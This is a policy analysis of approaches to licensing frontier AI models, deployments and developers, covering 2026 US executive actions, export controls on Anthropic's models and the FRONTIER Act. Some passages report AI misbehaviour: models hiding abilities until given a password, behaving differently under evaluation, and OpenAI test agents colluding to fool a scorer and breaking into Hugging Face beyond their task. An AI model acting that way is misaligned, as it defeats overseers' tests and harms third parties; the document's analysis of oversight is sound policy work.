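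Castro also fears political interference, in which the government could hold up all of a company's new models because of an unrelated dispute. Castro says approval powers would have changed Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, for example. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such interference harder, but officials could still delay a model by asking for more tests.

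Castro would rather expand cooperation between developers and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But informal arrangements can also pressure companies, and may lack the safeguards of a published law. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes the US framework of August 2026 as voluntary in name only.

### What a reviewer could learn

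The developer has the weights, knows how it trained them and can run whatever tests it likes. Carpenter and Ezell note that an organisation that only deploys a model may lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as thoroughly. So it makes sense to ask the developer for the evidence.

A developer may have good reason to hide a bad result. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. US regulators learned of this in 2015, when an employee told them against supervisors' instructions. An AI developer could submit one model and release another, or train a model to hide its abilities until it receives a password.

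Besides repeating tests, *Certified Safe* recommends legal protection for whistleblowers. It also relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the authority that will judge their next model. Drug companies have the same incentive, but it has not always been enough. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Those studies were due after approval, when the FDA had already given up its strongest leverage.

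Even honest evidence may not reveal much, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is and what it leads to. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, or reliable probabilities for the most serious ones. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

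Tests may also fail to predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. The test questions may have been in its training data, or the model may behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Clinical trials have many weaknesses, but a drug doesn't act differently because it is being tested.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that regulators can learn. A 1906 US law let the government remove dangerous drugs from the market but not stop them from reaching it. As pharmacology and statistics advanced, the government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. AI testing could improve similarly, with more realistic trial settings and methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning would help little if society could not recover from the first severe accident.

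Another reply, which Salvador discusses, is to do without exact probabilities. Developers would have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the remaining risk could not be plainly unacceptable. The authority could then certify that particular tests had not found particular abilities, which would be useful to know but is a much weaker claim than that the model is safe.

### Weights that nobody can recall

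A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies that other people hold. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that people had posted the weights on several websites within a week. Since running a model costs far less than training one, a leak lets many people use a model they could not have built.

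This is a strong argument for checking an open-weight model before its release. But a thief may take the weights before the developer applies to release them. Smith (2024) argued in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that rules for deployment alone would not deal with theft during training. Under one possible arrangement, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to launch it. Medicines pose less of a problem, because a drug that fails its trials can be stored with little risk that anyone will steal and use it.

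Castro points out that other countries will keep publishing open-weight models. US companies would then bear the cost of approval while determined attackers got similar abilities elsewhere. This limits what one country can achieve, but a delay may still be worthwhile because it gives people time to prepare. Security researchers often keep a newly discovered flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest similar caution before publishing the weights of a potentially dangerous model.

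Other countries might also raise their standards. European drug regulators once demanded less evidence than the FDA, and Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards the American approach. But a drug company needs permission to sell in each market, while anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad.

### Would the US Constitution allow it?

A US law requiring approval would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Castro compares AI models to publishing, where the United States has long rejected approval in advance. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights.

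*Bernstein v. Department of State*, a case from the 1990s, concerned an academic who needed an export licence to share encryption software. The trial court treated the software as speech. The appeal court did not extend this protection to object code, which instructs machines rather than communicating with people. Weights arguably resemble object code more than an academic paper, but the decision does not bind other courts, and whether weights are protected as speech remains an open question.

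Even if courts did protect models, Mark and Scher expect an approval law to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", a permit requirement with procedural safeguards. They think a law that kept AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark's summary of the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), presents the analysis as a starting point for further work.

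Free-speech groups take a broader view of the amendment. TechFreedom lawyer Corbin Barthold argues in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that the public has a constitutional right to receive what AI models produce. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* likens AI to the printing press and the camera. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, replies that recent Supreme Court decisions weaken such claims for chatbots, but is mainly defending measures to protect children. Laws that only require companies to publish information may also be vulnerable. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, see California as an early test.

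The legal outcome may depend on what the authority tests for. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* warns that restrictions on the use of AI may be unlawful if they regulate speech because of its content. An authority that refused a model because it could break into computer networks could argue that it was controlling a dangerous tool. Salvador's requirements would also cover bias and misinformation, and a refusal on those grounds would look much more like censorship. A certificate limited to a few severe dangers would be easier to defend in court.

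An existing agency probably could not introduce approval on its own. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, so Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. They also warn that the usual rulemaking process may be too slow for AI. Congress would have to let the regulator update its tests quickly, while setting limits clear enough for a court to enforce.

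## What is the case for licensing deployments or operators?

A certificate limited to a few severe dangers would leave most everyday harms unexamined. Whether a wrong dose reaches a patient, or a coding agent deletes a company's records, depends largely on who uses the model, what it can change and who checks its work. Supporters of deployment licences want an authority to examine those arrangements in each setting, while supporters of operator licensing want the authority to examine the company, including what the company does with models it has not released.

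### The same error in a game and in a hospital

Suppose a model gets one answer in 1,000 badly wrong. If a computer game uses it to write 100,000 lines of dialogue a day, about 100 will be strange, and nobody will be hurt. If the hospital group's doctors use it to check 2,000 doses a day, about two checks a day will be wrong. With the same model, doctors at one hospital who catch 95% of the errors will miss about 37 a year, while rushed doctors at another who catch only half will miss 365.

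Permissions matter as much as supervision. A coding agent that can only suggest changes needs less scrutiny than one that can install them on a live payment system.

A regulator who knows the field can also judge how much risk is acceptable. A health regulator can compare the hospital's 37 missed errors with the number doctors made before they had the model, and can send inspectors who know how a ward works. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, argued for regulating applications because the law would then focus on real harms and could make those most responsible directly liable. The European Commission started from a similar principle. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act could impose strict duties on a system that screened job applicants and none on a spam filter, as Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It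 Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

But a health regulator may know little about frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate their cybersecurity, biological and loss-of-control risks. A hospital inspector could judge whether doctors have time to check each draft, but would need someone else to test whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated.

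### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a formal way to make these decisions, the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS). It rates a deployment rather than a model. A deployment here means the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of shutting it down and its intended use. Each deployment gets five scores from 0 to 100, each with a margin of uncertainty.

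| Dimension | What it rates | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (R) | How likely and how severe harm would be | Wrong doses that reach patients |
| Alignment (A) | How well the system follows human goals, professional norms and the law | Whether its drafts follow clinical guidelines |
| Externality (E) | Wider effects, such as discrimination and lost jobs | Worse results for some groups of patients |
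| Control (C) | How reliably people can override or stop the system | Whether staff can switch it off during a shift |
| Auditability (T) | How complete and trustworthy the records are | Whether an investigator can trace a wrong dose to its cause |

The authority sets a threshold for each dimension, which can differ between countries and fields. It approves the deployment only if every score reaches its threshold, a rule that Saparning writes as:

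min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Here τ is the set of thresholds. If the hospital scores 85, 90, 80, 60 and 88, and every threshold is 75, the authority must refuse because control scored only 60, even though the average is 80.6. Suppose the hospital then requires a doctor to sign every draft, which raises its control score to 78, plus or minus 6 points. It still fails, because in safety-critical settings the bottom of the range, here 72, must also reach the threshold.

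An authority could also approve a deployment with conditions, such as fuller logs or a human veto. For low-risk office uses, it could apply a weighted average instead of the strict rule. The operator would receive a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, which insurers and customers could check automatically. The authority could revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved false, the thresholds rose, or the system changed beyond its approved scope.

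The definitions need correcting before anyone could use them. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on others. A high score on either would seem to mean a more dangerous deployment, but the rule makes sense only if high scores mean safer deployments.

More seriously, Saparning offers no evidence that the score predicts safety. The paper reports no pilot, experiment or comparison with real accidents, and relies on analogies with aircraft, medicines and finance. In a fair test, researchers would score several hundred deployments before launch, follow them for a year or two and check whether those with higher scores had fewer serious incidents. Two teams would also score the same deployments separately, to see whether they agreed. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether a threshold of 75 is strict, lax or irrelevant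 to safety.

Digital fingerprints of the evidence would show whether anyone had altered a file after submitting it, but not whether the file was accurate to begin with.

Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme first, by refusing to cover uncertified systems in places such as hospitals, ports and power grids. That could work for organisations that need insurance. Saparning also predicts that whoever runs the scoring would benefit from regulatory lock-in and earn a steady income from an indispensable certificate. An authority would therefore have good reason not to let the scoring company set the thresholds.

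### Too many deployments and too many purposes

Reviewing every deployment would take a very large staff. If a country had 200,000 organisations with five uses of AI each, and each review took 20 hours, the first round would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for 12,500 people at 1,600 hours each. If every licence had to be reviewed again for each new version of the underlying model, the three versions of Fable released between June and November 2026 would have tripled the work.

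An authority could instead license only the most dangerous uses, or approve a whole class at once, such as systems that draft notes for a doctor to check. But someone has to define these categories. Texas legislators tried to define important uses in House Bill 1709, which they considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments, not licences, wherever an AI decision could materially affect someone's access to things like jobs, loans or health care. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They fear such paperwork would discourage businesses from using AI, or leave every decision about it to senior managers, when much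 of the economic benefit comes from people experimenting with new uses.

A narrower definition would avoid the absurd cases but not help with a general assistant. The public chatbot may help the same person with homework, a tenancy agreement and chest pain in one afternoon. Safety standards usually begin with a product's intended use and the misuse its maker can foresee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An authority could license the chatbot for "general use by the public", but it would then mainly be reviewing the model and its filters, which is what model certification does.

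Some dangers also arise before anyone chooses a use for a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if training has made a model deceptive, its users will generally have little ability to notice or deal with the deception. A hospital can test whether the model reads a drug chart correctly, but it could hardly be expected to find out whether the model deceives its testers.

### People who never apply

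Someone planning a fraud could use one service to research victims, another to write messages and a third to imitate a voice. Each company might hold a valid licence and see only a harmless-looking request. An authority that licensed them separately would need to connect their records, which would raise privacy problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar danger from combining models. A capable agent might lack knowledge of dangerous biology, while a much weaker model has that knowledge but cannot act on it. The serious risk comes from using them together.

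Deployment licensing is harder to enforce for open-weight models, where it works best on people who already had reasons to be careful. A hospital that downloads a model will probably apply for a licence, since it has patients, insurers and a reputation to protect. A criminal who downloads the same model will not apply, and has no liability insurance to lose. The authority can punish unlicensed use if it finds out, but someone running a model on a private computer may leave little evidence.

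A government could go further and restrict who may possess a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think very dangerous and widely available models might conceivably justify this, but they warn of serious risks to personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international cooperation. They see a stronger case for protecting critical infrastructure against attackers who have such models, partly by using frontier models for defence.

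### The break-in at Hugging Face

A rule that starts at release also misses what a developer does with a model beforehand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model never intended for release. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. It had meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another.

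Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

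The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another. As far as METR could tell, the check the agents were trying to bypass did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to improve them, which a licensing authority would particularly want to know about.

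An OpenAI team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not realise what was happening. They had the affected system rebuilt, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and three days after it publicly disclosed a break-in.

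A deployment licence would not have applied, because OpenAI had not offered the model to anyone. Extending the rules to internal use might not have covered the July agents either, because they were being tested, not doing the company's work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as putting a system to work inside the company that built it, and distinguishes this from development.

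The incident also complicates the case for model certification. OpenAI ran the tests to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, which is much the same information a certifying authority would ask for. Tests for dangerous capabilities can be dangerous, so someone has to check how the developer runs them.

Internal use deserves attention even if no system escapes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will deploy their most advanced future systems internally first. Kwon and Casper note that staff often use versions trained to comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs. A company can keep changing such a system without a release that would prompt a review, and there are no outside customers to complain when it misbehaves.

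Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address it but rely on undefined terms such as "extensively". The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test and affects real systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the break-in shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

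Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted a wider California law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI also required its next model, Astra, to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, which works like a deployment licence that the company issues to itself.

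### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus frontier regulation mainly on the company rather than the model or its uses. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and estimate that five to ten US companies work at the frontier.

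Entity-based regulation settles which companies the law covers, but not what they must do. The lightest version might require developers to disclose their riskiest activities. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent audits before major decisions. The strictest would subject developers to oversight like that of nuclear power plants, with an operating licence for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options, and say they might disagree about which to choose.

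Their first reason for preferring the company is that models change too fast for a legal definition to keep up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Training compute is also hard to measure. A regulator has to decide, for example, whether to include the computing power used in generating training data or repeating part of a failed run.

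A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would discourage developers from looking for them. A company's spending is easier for legislators to follow and does not depend on what its tests find.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments over when an altered model becomes a new one. A developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between these reports, it would also disclose major decisions, whether it called them a new release, an update or a new combination of old models. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's research model months before any release. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and the people in charge at OpenAI did not understand what the agents were doing until 19 July. An inspector with access to the warnings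 from May might have understood sooner.

Certifying a model's weights would not cover dangers that lie outside the model. A foreign government might steal the design of a new training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, which can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight through a failure in their procedures. A drug company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. A chatbot is like the financial product because its developer keeps changing its filters, instructions and security. An open-weight model is more like the pill because its developer cannot change it after publication.

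California's SB 53 combines company and model thresholds. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that also train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This spares small companies, but it still requires measuring training compute, which is difficult.

### Large incumbents and small rivals

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already treat connected companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few firms.

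The effect on competition is harder to predict. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.25% of a $20 billion one. A high threshold protects start-ups, but a growing company would face the full cost just as it began to challenge the leaders. Established companies might also influence the rules. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a commentary on a proposed standards body, warns that the large companies funding it would have an incentive to let the threshold fall until it covered smaller rivals.

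The design of the supervisor could limit that influence. A July 2026 article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. It would enforce its own rules under a government agency that could hear appeals, which could then go to federal court. The Cato Institute cites the body that oversees US securities brokers as a precedent for using an industry's expertise this way. But AI has far fewer leading companies than the securities industry has brokers, so a few AI companies could dominate the organisation.

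Small companies with capable models are a more serious gap. The Tech Trenches commentary cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of pretraining, the long first stage of training, roughly triples every year. At that rate, reaching a given ability would take 1/27 as much computing in three years, and a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $19 million. A company could then build a model as dangerous as today's best on a budget far below $1 billion.

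Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could once track the companies scaling up pretraining by the resources they used, but sees growing evidence that this era is ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the objection but argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first. They say they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier.

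Finally, a company can follow good procedures and still make a bad product. It may have a risk officer, complete records and a well-rehearsed emergency plan, yet fail to discover that its model gives dangerous advice. Saparning similarly objects that management standards can confirm that a company followed the right steps without showing whether a particular system should run in a particular hospital.

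Procedures may also be too weak. ARI, a US advocacy group, says that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. An operator licence would need a minimum standard that the company could not rewrite and tests of the models themselves, much as the UN's driverless-vehicle rules combine an audit of the manufacturer with a safety case for the vehicle.

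### How far each route reaches

The table shows how the two routes apply to the hypothetical model's four uses and to tests before release. "Supervising the developer" means entity-based regulation with a strong inspector.

| Use | What a deployment licence reaches | What supervising the developer reaches | What can escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Age limits, filters and help for users in distress | Security, monitoring and response to incidents | Misuse spread over several companies' services |
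| Hospital fine-tune | Error rates and doctors' checks on this group's wards | The original model and how its developer trained it | Hidden faults that the hospital's tests do not reveal |
| Coding agent | What the agent can access and who can stop it | The original model and the developer's own safeguards | Poor management at the software company between reviews |
| Open weights | Organisations that apply before running a copy | The decision to publish | People who run or alter copies in private |
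| Tests before release | Nothing | How the developer contains and monitors its agents | Tests by companies below the spending threshold |

Neither the hospital group nor the software company would spend $1 billion on developing general AI models, so an inspector at the developer would learn little about how either one runs its AI system. Health regulators already supervise hospitals and could add the AI system to their inspections. The software company may have no such regulator. If its coding agents work for hours with little supervision, one operator licence for the company would be more useful than a separate licence for every customer.

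A deployment licence is less necessary for the chatbot, because its developer controls the weights, filters and service, and can change all three in a day. A supervisor who sees incident reports and can order a correction would protect every user at once.

With open weights, a supervisor has to act before the developer publishes the model. A law can also impose duties on people who later modify the model, if an authority can find them. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents.

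## What do governments review or approve today?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to obtain a safety certificate before releasing a frontier model. The US government asks developers to submit models voluntarily, but in June 2026 it forced one company to take two models offline. The European Union supervises models without approving them, and has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive purposes. China requires companies to file chatbots and similar public services before launch. Applications built on a filed model go through a lighter procedure.

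### The American order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Two months later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

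A developer can volunteer to have a model assessed and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early. The developer can also work with officials to choose these partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners receive the model.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Formally, the government examines the model, but the developer needs no permission and officials cannot stop the release.

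### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government used a different power, export law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction included foreigners living in the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

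Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The one it had reviewed consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new launches, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

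Lutnick did give a general reason. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. That risk would not depend on whether a particular jailbreak was serious, so both accounts may be true.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. The controls still applied to every organisation the administration had not explicitly approved, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

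The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

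The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Export controls normally restrict transfers of sensitive technology, but Anthropic's customers did not receive the model's weights. They sent requests to a model running on computers that Anthropic controlled. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), this use of the law was unprecedented, and there are open legal questions about whether the government can decide who uses an AI system.

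For 19 days, the United States required a licence for a frontier model, but the licence depended mainly on who the customer was. A hospital's procedures for checking doses would probably not have affected its application.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The next day, OpenAI gave around 20 companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

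Accounts of the government's role differ. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it simply notified officials. But Quartz (2026) reported a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

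The restricted stage lasted about two weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress later quoted Axios's wording as evidence of an approval system.

For both companies, the government influenced when the public could use a model and which organisations could use it before then. Deciding when a model is ready for everyone resembles model certification. Choosing the early users is closer to granting a deployment licence, although that would normally require someone to examine what each user planned to do.

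A CNBC report of 17 July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), suggested that officials wanted to keep this influence. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which organisations could have the latest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases.

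### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. It did not release the document or disclose the test measures or starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies the next day.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. One source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Companies can reportedly submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several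 agencies.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also leaves a large gap in security, because several of the open models closest in capability to the best American models come from Chinese companies that worry the US government.

During a review, the submitted model reportedly stays in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's employees. If so, the framework covers internal use, but only for a month near the end of development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before the company had a product to submit for review.

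The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its gaps. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from left and right had asked for its publication, and that open-source developers had largely missed the private preview.

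In late September, six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also agreed with the administration to adopt internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

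In December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. These promises move American policy towards supervising the company. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that they are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

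### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it. The government forced Anthropic's models offline, which gave OpenAI good reason to accept a request two weeks later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The two organisations usually disagree about regulation, so the description is more than a partisan complaint.

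The White House can cite the June order, which disclaims licensing, and its official's denial that it approves releases. An executive order also cannot create a new licensing duty unless a law passed by Congress authorises it, a point De Mooy (2026) makes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, although she is otherwise critical of the process. OpenAI broke no known rule by planning an open launch, and no published rule would have penalised it for going ahead.

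Anthropic needed prior approval in June, at least for foreign users. OpenAI probably wasn't legally required to get it, but acted as though it was. The review in the August framework is a consultation if a company can launch on day 31 even when officials object. But if officials can extend the review, or will use export controls against a company that launches anyway, the company needs their permission in practice. De Mooy notes that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends.

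### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would replace much of this discretion with written rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers of developers, each with the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
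| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; register; have an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verifier |

The bill counts affiliated companies together and measures the amounts over 36 months. A developer could therefore enter the "large" tier by spending an average of $333 million a year, a third of the yearly figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an illustration.

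The licences in this bill are for the verifiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue them and oversee the verifiers, which would have access to a developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requires estimates that, as Carpenter and Ezell pointed out, nobody can yet make reliably, so two competent verifiers might disagree. The developer would also choose its own verifier, so the bill provides for an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

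A verifier could not block a launch, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Back to back, the two orders could restrict a model for 135 days before renewal was needed. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

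"Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws would be unlikely to qualify. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have prevented the June controls, because Lutnick's stated reason was the danger of foreign military use, and a future Secretary could try the same approach.

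The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, such as those in California's SB 53. The federal government would supervise developers, while states would keep much of their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's page lists no later action. President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

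### Europe's separate rules for models and systems

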